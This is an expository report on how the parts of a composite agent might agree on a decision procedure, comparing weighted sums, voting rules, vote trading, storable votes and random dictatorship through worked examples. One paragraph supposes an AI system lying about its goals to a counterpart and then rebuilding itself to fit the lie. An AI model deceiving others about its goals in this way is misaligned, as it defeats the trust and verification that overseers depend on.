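# How the parts of one agent could choose a way to decide: markets, delegation, voting and random dictatorship compared

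## Why parts of one agent would bargain over how to decide

A composite agent is made of smaller agents, called subagents. Each subagent has its own beliefs and goals and can act on them strategically, and the composite makes decisions through some procedure applied to all of them. Firms and states are composite agents, and on some accounts human minds are too. The comparison between a divided soul and a state goes back to Plato.

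Work on how such an agent could decide draws on decision theory (how a single agent should choose under uncertainty), social choice theory (how to turn many preferences into one choice) and mechanism design (how to write rules that still work when everyone pursues their own interests). Much of that work concerns which outcome a group should pick. But the parts of a composite agent will keep making decisions together long after they join up, and they cannot list those decisions in advance. They may therefore do better to agree on a decision procedure, a rule that turns whatever the subagents report or do into one choice. Examples include a vote, a lottery over who decides, a division of responsibilities, and a market in which the subagents bet on events or bid for the right to act.

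Not every collection of agents is itself an agent. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit uses an empirical test based on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which asks whether treating the collection as having beliefs and desires helps to predict what it does. This often helps with a corporation but probably not with a crowd in a shopping mall, where an observer would do better to study the shoppers individually. Kulveit is interested in systems where both the whole and its parts pass the test, and knows of no good mathematical theory for them. Some agents have no agents inside them. For example, a simple chess program can pursue its goal just by searching through moves and scoring positions with a fixed formula.

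### A divided diner and a procrastinator

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe Kira, who is torn between moral views while choosing dinner. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to the view that the welfare of animals such as pigs matters too but that of clams is negligible, 10% to the view that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20% to an absolute prohibition on eating pork. If she acts on the view she finds most likely, she orders the pie, though she is 60% sure that this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance. Neither method accounts for how much is at stake under each view. On the human-welfare view, the wrong order means a slightly less enjoyable dinner.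 On the others, it may mean the slaughter of an animal whose welfare matters, or a breach of an absolute rule.

Newberry and Ord suggest that Kira imagine a parliament with 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates for the four views, who bargain and then vote. They expect the parliament to choose the curry because, although many delegates would not put it first, none would object to it strongly. The delegates are subagents, and the number of delegates for each view is its weight, or agreed share of influence.

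A divided person can settle a disagreement about money more easily, because money can be split. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant write in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, giving to each charity in proportion to their credence in the moral theories that recommend it. Most decisions, such as what to order for dinner, are harder to split.

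The parts can also be everyday objectives rather than moral views. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent with two objectives, work and play, each with its own reward and its own degree of patience. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the play part, and that value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the work part, and that value falls by only a tenth with each day of delay. The agent scores each plan by adding the two parts' valuations. Playing today and working every day after scores 3.20, working every day from today scores 3.00, and playing every day scores 1.00. So the agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow the scores are the same, so it plays again. Because it makes the same choice every day, it ends up playing forever, which is the lowest-scoring of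 the three plans.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The procrastinator decides by adding up the parts' valuations. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) proved that, under certain assumptions, this is the only consistent way for a group to choose.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the assumptions exactly. Every member of the group ranks gambles as an expected utility maximiser: one can assign numbers (utilities) to the outcomes so that the member always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. The group as a whole ranks gambles in the same manner, with utilities of its own. And the group respects unanimity: if every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if in addition some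 member strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it too. It follows that the group ranks gambles by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities,

$U_{group} = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n$

with positive weights that stay the same from one decision to the next.

If all members are indifferent between two gambles, the group must be too, so its ranking can depend only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing two gambles, say with a 30% chance of playing one and a 70% chance of playing the other, mixes each member's expected utility and the group's in the same proportions. The group's expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of $U_1$ to $U_n$, possibly plus a constant, because no other function of them mixes in this way.

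Greaves collects the main objections to each assumption. Some philosophers doubt that a group's ranking has to obey expected utility theory. Others, who value equality for its own sake, reject unanimity over gambles, because a gamble that looks good to everyone beforehand may leave people very unequal afterwards. There is also a long dispute about whether utilities of this kind measure well-being, and so whether Harsanyi had really defended utilitarianism. That dispute matters less for composite agents, because their parts bargain over what they want, whether or not getting it would make them better off.

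A more important assumption of the theorem, which Pitis points out, is that all the members and the group use the same probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a case where they don't. A robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Nobody has seen the cake yet, but Alice is 90% sure that it is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. An even split would give each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that arrangement. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot carry it out. With equal weights, it would split the cake whatever its colour, since 20 + 20 is more than 30. If the weights were unequal enough for one person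 to get the whole cake, that same person would get it whatever its colour. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient agent would instead shift its weights over time towards whichever party had better predicted what the agent observed.

Differences in patience also make an agent's parts hard to combine. Pitis proves that no general method of combining parts with different discount rates can meet Harsanyi's conditions and also guarantee that the agent sticks to its plans, unless its rewards may depend on its history. For example, an agent that remembered playing yesterday could stop rewarding itself for playing more.

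### Ngo's case for agreeing on a procedure

All of this still treats the composite as maximising a repaired sum. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI to work independently, argued in March 2025 that we should go beyond such a sum.

Ngo's example also has an Alice, a Bob and a cake, but here both value each extra slice as much as the last. Suppose they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. If the weights favour one of them, that person gets the whole cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent about who gets the cake, so the smallest bribe from either side would decide it. Alice and Bob might well want their joint agent to care about fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their two utilities can't include fairness as a third value.

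A coin toss, which may seem the obvious remedy, has two problems. An expected utility maximiser never ranks a lottery between two results above both of those results, so an agent that insisted on tossing the coin would not be one. The second problem is practical and more serious, because once the coin has landed, the loser gets nothing more from the deal and has a strong incentive to renege.

Someone who knew both Alice's and Bob's utilities might average them, but Alice and Bob have to ask each other what their utilities are, and either of them can lie.

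Ngo concludes that subagents who can't guarantee each other's honesty will want a procedure that each of them does best by following. The best-known one is the children's rule for sharing a cake, in which one child cuts and the other chooses. That rule covers only one kind of problem, so Ngo lists five simple procedures with a wider reach:

1. Each subagent alone takes one type of decision.
2. A random draw picks which subagent takes which decision.
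3. The subagents vote between two options.
4. One subagent chooses which other subagent will decide.
5. Different types of decision go to different mechanisms.

Each of these gives the subagents some control over decisions they didn't foresee when they made the bargain, which is Ngo's main reason for bargaining over procedures. In bargaining theory, the parties usually agree on an outcome, which works when they have one decision to make. Parties with a lifetime of decisions ahead would have to agree on an outcome for every situation that might arise, and they can't list those situations in advance.

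Newberry and Ord ran into the same difficulty with the parliament in Kira's head. It could meet once and settle every choice of her life. That would leave the most room for compromise but offer next to no practical guidance, because nobody can think such a decision through. Meeting afresh for each decision is workable, but if delegates cannot give way on a matter they hardly care about in return for getting their way later on one they care about a great deal, they may end up with a series of choices that all of them like less than another series they could have had. A procedure for unforeseen decisions will usually lose some value in this way, and how much depends on the procedure.

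Ngo also admits that a composite agent built on a procedure is harder to reason about than an expected utility maximiser. An expected utility maximiser is easy to describe because it does whatever best serves its goals, given its beliefs, while a procedure has no beliefs or goals of its own in any obvious sense. Ngo tentatively guesses that idealised bargaining would often end in a blend of prediction markets, auctions and voting, whose prices and votes could stand in for beliefs and goals.

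Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) later examined, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, whether the parts gain from joining in the first place. They model each subagent (such as a person's drive to eat, sleep or play) as a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both what the subagent expects and what it wants. An outcome's value to a subagent is the logarithm of the probability the subagent assigns it. A subagent gains by joining if this value is higher on average under the composite agent's distribution than under its own.

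The answer depends on how the composite combines its members' distributions. If it takes a weighted average, which Lee and colleagues liken to drawing a dictator by lot, no member can gain without another losing. If it multiplies the members' probabilities together, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and rescales the result, every member can gain at once, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. So, at least in this model, there are composites that every part has reason to join. But the model assumes each subagent's distribution is known, and Ngo worried that subagents may lie.

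### The objection from efficiency

Several readers thought that Ngo had given up on expected utility too early. One argued that two agents about to merge should choose a merger on the Pareto frontier, where neither can gain expected utility unless the other loses some, since otherwise another merger would suit them both better. The reader added that the mergers on this frontier are the ones that produce an agent that maximises a weighted sum of the two agents' expected utilities.

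The mathematics behind this is sound. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal for two parties exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. The proof assumes that the parties can choose randomly between policies at the start, which makes the set of achievable utility pairs convex. Through any point on the set's outer edge, there is therefore a straight line with the whole set on one side, and the line's slope gives the weights. The weights pick out a single point where the edge bends, but if part of the edge is straight, as with Ngo's cake, the merged agent is indifferent between all the points on it. For that case, the reader suggested that the parties toss a weighted coin at the outset and then maximise only the winner's utility.

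Another reader objected to the example itself. An agent that values every slice equally should welcome a merged agent that gives all the cake to whichever party takes fewer resources to serve. If each party is equally likely to be that one, each gets all of a larger supply half the time, which averages more than an even share of a smaller supply. If each extra slice is instead worth less than the last, the three bad options disappear. For example, with Critch and Russell's figures, an agent with equal weights splits the cake.

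Ngo accepted the points about the example but replied that the bargain fails once conditions are even slightly less than ideal. If cake goes to whoever is cheaper to serve, each party has a reason to lie about its costs. Once a party learns that it will get no more cake, it has a reason to walk out. Outsiders can also exploit the arrangement. For example, a friend of Alice's might offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, and so get the pair to spend their joint budget on her.

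Ngo answered the argument from the frontier with the example of a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions, their choices will sometimes clash, which is inefficient. It would be efficient for one spouse to decide everything while giving due weight to the other's wishes. Few people would agree to that, because nothing would make the spouse in charge give those wishes due weight, so both keep some power and accept the inefficiency.

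One proposal for how the parties could prove their goals to each other was that an AI system hand over its resources to a successor that both sides had watched being built to an agreed design. Ngo thought this would work only if the code states the goals explicitly, not if they are inside a neural network that nobody can read. Even with explicit goals, a system might benefit from lying about what it wanted and then rebuilding itself to fit the lie.

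The frontier argument is right about parties who know each other's utilities and can make a merger binding. Subagents that remain strategic after they join can't count on either condition, but they can still use the frontier to measure how much a given procedure wastes.

### Honesty, and before and after

A procedure is incentive-compatible if each subagent does best by reporting truthfully, given stated assumptions about the others. The strongest form of this property is strategyproofness, which means that truthful reporting is best whatever the others do.

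Cutting and choosing illustrates the difference between strategyproofness and incentive compatibility. A cutter who divides the cake into two pieces it values equally gets half the value whatever the chooser does. But suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, the cutter likes both equally, and it knows the chooser cares only for chocolate. The cutter can then put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. The chooser takes the piece with more chocolate, and the cutter keeps about three quarters of the cake. So the rule is not strategyproof. It is incentive-compatible only under a further assumption, such as that the cutter guards against the worst the chooser could do.

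An arrangement can be judged ex ante, before anyone has drawn the lottery or learned the facts, or ex post, afterwards. An outcome is Pareto-dominated when another is at least as good for every subagent and better for at least one. Whether an outcome is dominated can depend on when it is judged. In Critch and Russell's case, the bet on the cake's colour dominates the even split ex ante, since Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet and only 20 from the split. The bet does not dominate the split ex post, because one of them has no cake and would much rather have half.

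### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

A composite agent can reward subagents for accurate predictions about, say, whether it will rain today, because the truth turns up sooner or later. As Ngo observes, values have no such feedback. No event will settle whether it is wrong to eat meat, which is a basic moral question in Newberry and Ord's terms. Subagents may also deserve influence for different reasons in disputes about facts and disputes about values. Greaves reports an argument by the economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes, but that their beliefs about the world deserve no such deference. Many real disputes involve both facts and values. Kira's delegates could disagree about whether clams feel anything, and also about whether it would matter if they did.

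This report compares the procedures on the same two small examples, one of each kind. In the values example, three subagents choose one of four options. The table gives each subagent's weight and its utility for each option.

| Subagent | Weight | P | Q | R | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B | 35% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 25% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

Subagents A, B and C favour P, Q and R respectively, and each of these options is worthless to the other two subagents. K is a compromise with a utility of 0.7 for all three. This means each subagent is indifferent between K for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of its favourite and a 30% chance of something worth 0 to it. No future event could prove any of the three subagents mistaken.

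In the facts example, five subagents must settle a yes-or-no question whose answer will later be known. Yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The subagents differ only in what they have seen. Each has seen one signal, and the signals err independently. Using only its own signal, one subagent would be right with probability 0.9, another 0.7, and the other three 0.6 each.

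## Voting among subagents

In a vote, each subagent reports which option it favours, or how it ranks all of them, and a fixed rule picks the winner from the reports and the subagents' weights. With two options, the obvious rule is weighted majority, where the option with more than half of the weight wins. This rule is strategyproof, meaning that a subagent does at least as well by voting honestly as by voting dishonestly, whatever the others do. If a subagent that prefers yes votes no, its weight moves from yes to no, which can turn a win for yes into a loss but never a loss into a win. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) proves that for an odd number of voters, simple majority is the only strategyproof rule that always gives a single winner and treats all voters alike and both options alike.

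Different weights can give subagents the same power in such a vote. In the values example, any two of the three subagents can outvote the third, so weights of 40, 35 and 25% give them the same power over a yes-or-no question as weights of 34, 33 and 33%. But a subagent with 51% would decide every question alone.

Majority voting also ignores how much each voter cares. In an example from Drexl and Kleiner (2014), in *Preference Intensities in Repeated Collective Decision-Making*, ten of a village's hundred citizens would each pay $20 to change a law, and the other ninety would each pay $1 to keep it. The change loses by 90 votes to 10, though it is worth $200 to its supporters and only $90 to its opponents. (The worst-case loss of this kind is a rule's distortion, which the next section takes up.)

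### Three or more options

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting its ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that when at least three options can win, any strategyproof rule that picks a single winner from the voters' rankings is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's favourite always wins. The theorem does not assume that voters count equally, so it also covers weighted votes.

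The proof Grossi gives uses blocking coalitions. A coalition is blocking if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the less preferred one cannot win. Under a strategyproof rule with three possible winners, if two coalitions are blocking, the voters who belong to both also form a blocking coalition. In the values example, it would be natural to let any two subagents block, since any two have a majority. But the A–B and B–C coalitions share only B, so B could block alone, which would make it a dictator. The same argument would make A and C dictators too, and there cannot be three. In general, repeatedly taking the overlap of blocking coalitions leads to a single voter who can block alone.

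Plurality voting, in which each subagent names one option and the option with the largest total wins, can reward insincere voting. If A, B and C vote sincerely, P wins with 40%, and B and C get nothing. If B and C both vote for the compromise K, it wins with 60% and all three subagents get 0.7. Neither B nor C gains by switching back to its favourite, because P would then win again. No two subagents could both gain by switching together to another option, because every other option gives more than 0.7 to only one subagent.

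The Roman Senate once voted this way. A consul had died, and the senators had to decide what to do with his freedmen, who might have killed him. In Grossi's version, 102 senators wanted to acquit them, 101 to banish them and 100 to execute them. Pliny, who presided and favoured acquittal, called for a plurality vote. The senators who wanted execution voted for banishment, which won.

This kind of manipulation takes coordination. If B alone switches to K, P still wins, so sincere voting is also stable against a change in any one subagent's vote. B and C each need some way to know that the other would switch too. But once B is voting for K, C gains by misreporting its favourite, which is the single-voter manipulation that the theorem is about.

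Another reason to choose K is that it is the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each rival. It beats P by 60 to 40, Q by 65 to 35 and R by 75 to 25 in head-to-head votes. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a judge with a similar problem. She is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She gives 35% credence to a view that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal; 34% to one that ranks the retrial first and conviction last; and 31% to one that ranks acquittal first and conviction last. Plurality voting would choose conviction. But no view ranks the retrial last, and it beats each alternative with at least 65% of her credence. MacAskill and colleagues think it is clearly the right choice.

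A rule that elects the Condorcet winner would pick K from honest rankings, but it needs a fallback for when there is no Condorcet winner, and subagents can exploit that fallback. Suppose it picks the option with the best record in head-to-head votes and breaks ties by first-place weight. Subagent A can then falsely rank K last, in the order P, Q, R, K. If subagents abstain between options they value equally, K now loses to both Q and R. P and Q each win two contests and lose one, and P wins on the tie-break, which raises A's utility from 0.7 to 1.

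The theorem does not apply in some special cases. If the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, the group can pick the median favourite, and nobody gains by lying. Three friends choosing between a short, a medium and a long hike may be in this position. The subagents in the values example are not, because K would have to lie next to P, Q and R, and a place on a line has only two neighbours. Choosing one ballot at random also gives nobody a reason to lie, but it has drawbacks that the next section describes.

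*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that even a random misreport by a randomly chosen voter has a non-negligible chance of getting that voter a better result, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or close to having only two possible winners. To manipulate a vote deliberately, a voter must usually know a good deal about the other ballots, so large elections with secret ballots are better protected than votes among a few subagents that have interacted for years.

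Manipulation does more harm under some voting rules than others. In the values example it helps, since it replaces P with a compromise that gives two more subagents something they want. Grossi also reports that plurality loses little, as measured by the winner's score, when voters start from honest ballots and then take turns adjusting them. The Borda rule gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. Its inventor, Jean-Charles de Borda, replied to complaints about manipulation that his scheme was "intended for only honest men". The result for this rule is much worse than for plurality.

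### Questions of fact

When subagents disagree about a fact, a vote can pool what they know as well as settle the dispute. The classic result is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Suppose that an odd number of voters choose between two answers, that each is right with the same probability $p > 1/2$, and that their errors are independent given the true answer. Then a majority is at least as likely to be right as any one voter, and its accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. With $p = 0.6$, three voters are right 65% of the time, five voters 68% and 101 voters about 98%.

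The accuracy rises because two extra voters change the result only if the existing margin is a single vote. They then correct a wrong decision if both are right, and overturn a right one if both are wrong. Grossi's proof shows that corrections are more common than new errors, in the ratio $p$ to $1-p$.

Subagents usually differ in accuracy, and then equal votes are wasteful. The best weights follow from Bayes' rule. Let subagent $i$ be right with probability $q_i$, whichever answer is true, and let yes and no be equally likely beforehand. Because the errors are independent, the probabilities of the individual votes multiply, and the odds in favour of yes, given all the votes, are

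$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{votes})} = \prod_{i \text{ votes yes}} \frac{q_i}{1-q_i} \times \prod_{i \text{ votes no}} \frac{1-q_i}{q_i}$

Yes is the better answer when these odds exceed 1, which is when their logarithm is above zero. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each yes vote adds $\ln\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}$ and each no vote subtracts it. So the group is right most often if it holds a weighted majority vote with weights

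$w_i = \ln\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}$

Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush and to Shapley and Grofman, who published it in the 1980s. If one answer is more likely than the other beforehand, or one error is worse than the other, the weights stay the same but the threshold changes.

In the facts example, the subagent that is right with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, the one at 0.7 gets 0.85, and the three at 0.6 get 0.41 each. The four weaker subagents have a combined weight of 2.06, so the best weighted vote always follows the strongest subagent, even when the other four all disagree with it.

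The same weights show when new members help. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2017), in *Are Two Better than One?*, find that adding two members always improves accuracy if their optimal weights sum to more than that of any existing member. Two subagents with accuracy 0.6 have a combined weight of 0.81, slightly less than the 0.85 of one subagent with accuracy 0.7. If the two join the more accurate one and all three vote as equals, accuracy falls from 0.700 to 0.696.

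These weights depend only on accuracy, not on the shares of influence that subagents might agree on when they join. Somebody has to know how accurate each subagent is, and a subagent that wants power has a reason to overstate its own accuracy. Dietrich shows that under some further assumptions the group can avoid measuring accuracy by asking each subagent for its probability of yes, $x_i$, and adding up $\ln\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}$. But then a subagent can gain influence by reporting 0.99 instead of 0.7. *Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) shows that some betting markets reproduce weighted votes without anyone having to measure accuracy, as discussed in the section on prediction markets.

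### Shared errors and strategic silence

If voters' errors are not independent, the majority can be right less often than each voter is. Suppose that on 40% of questions all three voters are right, and on the rest just one is right, each equally often. Every voter is then right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 40% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. In *Jury Theorems* (2016), they also argue that independence and competence are in tension. If all the voters have read the same misleading report, their errors may well be independent given the report, but each voter is then more likely to be wrong than right. The parts of one person share the same senses and memories, so the same evidence is likely to mislead them often.

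Even voters who all want the right answer may vote against their own evidence. A vote matters only when it changes the result, so a strategic voter considers what the others' votes would reveal in that case. Suppose a jury of five needs unanimity to convict, and each juror's private impression is right with probability 0.7. A juror who thinks the defendant innocent affects the verdict only if the other four have voted to convict. If those four voted honestly, the odds of guilt are nearly 13 to 1 even after counting the juror's own doubts, so the juror votes to convict. When everyone reasons like this, a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence of guilt. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that unanimity pools information poorly for this reason.

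Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, propose a voting rule for groups that want to change the status quo only if nobody loses by it. Each member can vote yes, no or veto, and a change passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes. A member who is sure to lose vetoes, so the others are free to vote on their evidence. In their model, this rule does at least as well as both majority rule and unanimity for all parameter values. However, the model covers only a single decision. Over many decisions, a subagent could threaten vetoes to extract concessions.

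David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that when all members are equally competent, honest voting is an equilibrium under the best voting rule, meaning that no member gains by being the only one to depart from it. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2006) extends the analysis to members who share a goal but differ in competence. Honest voting is still an equilibrium when votes are weighted optimally, but it may not be when votes are equal, and some members may then do better to ignore their own opinions. In one case, two members are each wrong a third of the time and the third is never wrong. An honest majority vote is right with probability 8/9, but if one of the weaker members always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel out and the infallible member decides. The four weaker subagents in the facts example could do the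 same, with two voting yes and two voting no, so that the strongest decides.

All this requires the subagents to share a goal. With two options, strategyproofness guarantees only that subagents vote for the result they want, which may differ from the answer they believe. If Kira's delegates voted on whether clams feel pain, knowing that dinner depended on the answer, those who wanted clam linguine would have a reason to vote no even if they believed the answer was yes.

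### How to count subagents

A voting rule needs a list of voters, and it may be unclear where one subagent ends and another begins. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, whose utilitarian credence is spread evenly over ten slightly different versions. If the most credible theory decides, egoism wins by 10% to 9%, even if all ten versions recommend the same act. Plurality voting avoids this if the ten versions vote for the same option, because their votes then add up to 90%. But egoism still wins if each version votes for a slightly different plan.

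To settle when two versions of a theory count as one, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed merging two theories only if the decision-maker is certain that they will never disagree about what to do. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of a person who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in the view that benefits to the worse off count for more. This person is unsure exactly how much more, so the 98% splits into 98 versions with 1% each, which differ only in very rare cases. Under the proposed rule, these versions are all separate theories, and utilitarianism decides because its 2% is the largest share.

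Similar strategic subagents gain by merging into a party if the largest subagent decides, and by splitting if each subagent has one vote regardless of its size. Dividing a subagent's weight among its parts removes the gain from splitting but not the gain from merging. Head-to-head votes do better here, because any of the ten utilitarian plans would beat the egoist one by 90 to 10, provided that all ten versions prefer one another's plans to the egoist's.

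MacAskill and colleagues favour the Borda rule when moral views provide only rankings, but its result can depend on which options are listed. Suppose 60% of the weight prefers X to Y and 40% prefers Y to X. X wins until someone adds Y′, a copy of Y that everyone finds slightly worse. The majority then ranks X, Y, Y′ and the minority ranks Y, Y′, X. X scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and Y scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so Y wins. A minority can therefore win under this rule by proposing an option that nobody would choose.

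### Many votes in a row

A composite agent that votes on each decision separately may also contradict itself. Suppose three subagents have equal weights. The first prefers X to Y and Y to Z, the second prefers Y to Z and Z to X, and the third prefers Z to X and X to Y. Two of the three then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This majority cycle, which Condorcet discovered, means that whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. It also means that an agent holding X would pay a small fee to swap it for Z, another to swap Z for Y, and a third to swap Y for X, leaving it with X again and less money.

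Newberry and Ord consider this a major theoretical defect of their parliament, but one that is almost unavoidable if the parliament is to resist fanaticism, in which a view with a tiny credence dominates because it implies enormous stakes. A fixed number of delegates prevents that, because a view gets no extra influence if it implies that every decision is vital.

Separate votes can produce the wasteful series of choices that Newberry and Ord warned of, even when there are no cycles and every subagent votes honestly. Suppose A, B and C each make one proposal and vote on all three. Each proposal is worth 5 to the subagent that made it and −1 to each of the others. Every proposal fails by two votes to one, so all three subagents end up with nothing. If all the proposals had passed, each subagent would have gained 5 − 2 = 3.

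Vote trading is the oldest remedy. Subagent A can promise to support B's proposal if B supports A's. The table shows what each subagent gets from some of the possible deals.

| Proposals that pass | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A's and B's | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| B's only | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| A's and C's | 4 | −2 | 4 |

The deal among all three is the fairest, but A and B do better by leaving C out, which makes C worse off than if nobody had traded. C can then offer to support B's proposal if B drops A's, a deal that B and C both prefer. A can answer with an offer to C that A and C both prefer, and so on. Unless promises are binding, a new offer can break any deal. Trading also rewards dishonesty, since a subagent can pretend to oppose a proposal to win concessions for giving way, and can break its promise once its own proposal has passed.

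The economist Alessandra Casella proposed a remedy that needs no promises. Under storable votes, each subagent receives one new vote per decision and can use it at once or save it for a later decision that matters more. Drexl and Kleiner report that this raises welfare when there are two voters. A related scheme by Rafael Hortala-Vallve gives each voter a stock of votes to spread over a known list of decisions. If A, B and C in the example above have three votes each, they can put all their votes on their own proposals, and all three pass. A subagent that wanted to block a rival's proposal would need all three of its votes just to force a tie, leaving none for its own proposal.

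But neither scheme is strategyproof, because the best number of votes to cast depends on how many the others cast. A subagent may bluff about what it cares about so that rivals waste votes, or join another in spending spare votes against a third. Drexl and Kleiner report that in Hortala-Vallve's setting, only ordinary voting rules are strategyproof, and those ignore how strongly voters care. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed that linking enough similar decisions can bring the results arbitrarily close to the best possible. That requires patient voters, identical kinds of decision and accurate beliefs about how preferences are distributed. A composite agent facing unforeseen decisions can't count on any of these.

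Drexl and Kleiner study two voters who face a long series of yes-or-no proposals. They consider more robust schemes, in which honesty stays optimal even for a voter who learns how strongly the other feels about the current proposal. Many schemes meet this requirement, including some that ration vetoes, with future influence taking the place of money. But under standard assumptions about how preferences are distributed, no such scheme that always respects unanimous agreement yields higher welfare than the best simple voting rule. The gains from storable votes therefore presumably depend on voters not knowing each other's current preferences too well. Whether the result extends to three or more voters is an open question.

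## Drawing the deciding subagent by lot

With three or more possible winners, a rule that picks one winner from rankings is strategyproof only if the same subagent always decides. Drawing the deciding subagent by lot is fairer, because each subagent decides some of the time. Under random dictatorship, every subagent names one option. The composite agent then draws one subagent, with probability equal to its weight, and takes the option that subagent named. In the values example, P wins with probability 0.40, Q with 0.35 and R with 0.25.

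A subagent's ballot matters only if the lottery draws it, and then that ballot alone decides the outcome. Each subagent therefore does best by naming its true favourite, whatever the others do. If it has several equal favourites, it can name them all and let a second draw choose among them.

The lottery also makes a subagent's weight easy to interpret, as its chance of deciding. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) measures a group's power by the chance of winning that it can guarantee to an option of its choice. Under majority rule, this chance jumps from 0 to 1 as the group passes half of the weight, while under random dictatorship it equals the group's weight. Subagents in the lottery therefore gain nothing by splitting or merging. If ten versions of utilitarianism have 9% of the weight each, there is a 90% chance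 that one of them decides, even if each prefers a slightly different plan.

On questions of fact, a lottery does not pool the subagents' evidence. If the five subagents in the facts example have equal chances of being drawn, the group is right with probability 0.68, the average of their accuracies. A simple majority vote of the same five is right with probability 0.82. Giving the more accurate subagents larger chances would help, but no lottery among the five can do better than 0.9, the accuracy of the best subagent.

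### Gibbard's theorem

In 1977, Allan Gibbard proved that when there are at least three options, the only strategyproof lotteries that respect unanimity are random dictatorships in which each subagent's chance of being chosen is fixed in advance. The result covers procedures that take each subagent's ranking of the options, without ties, and assign each option a probability of winning. Such a procedure is strategyproof if no subagent can ever raise its expected utility by misreporting its ranking, whatever utilities underlie that ranking. It respects unanimity if an option is certain to win when every subagent ranks it first.

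The result follows from Gibbard's more general theorem that every strategyproof lottery is a random mixture of rules that each either depend on one subagent's ballot or allow only two options to win. A procedure that respects unanimity cannot include a rule that allows only X and Y to win, because that rule violates unanimity when everyone ranks Z first. A rule that depends on one subagent's ballot must always pick that subagent's favourite, because otherwise it would violate unanimity when the others had the same favourite. The procedure must therefore be a random dictatorship.

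The theorem lets the subagents agree on any weights, but its unanimity condition is weak because it concerns only first places. In the values example, the lottery gives A, B and C expected utilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, while K would give each of them 0.7. K therefore Pareto-dominates the lottery ex ante, but it never wins because no subagent ranks it first. Ex post, the outcome is always Pareto-efficient, because the winning option is some subagent's favourite and any change would make that subagent worse off.

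### The price in welfare

K's advantage is easy to see when a table lists the utilities, but a voting rule usually has only rankings to work with. Distortion measures how much worse this can make the result, as the worst-case ratio between the total disutility of the option a rule picks and the lowest total disutility possible. Most recent work treats disutility as distance. Voters and options are points in some space, each voter ranks the options from nearest to furthest, and the rule must do well whatever the distances are.

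*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) gives an example with two voters and two options, a and b, that are one unit apart. The first voter prefers a and the second prefers b. If the first voter is located at a and the second is halfway between the options, the voters' total distance is 0.5 to a and 1.5 to b. If the second voter is at b and the first is halfway, the totals are reversed. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule without chance may pick an option whose total distance is three times that of the other. A coin toss has an expected total distance of 1 in either case, only twice the minimum.

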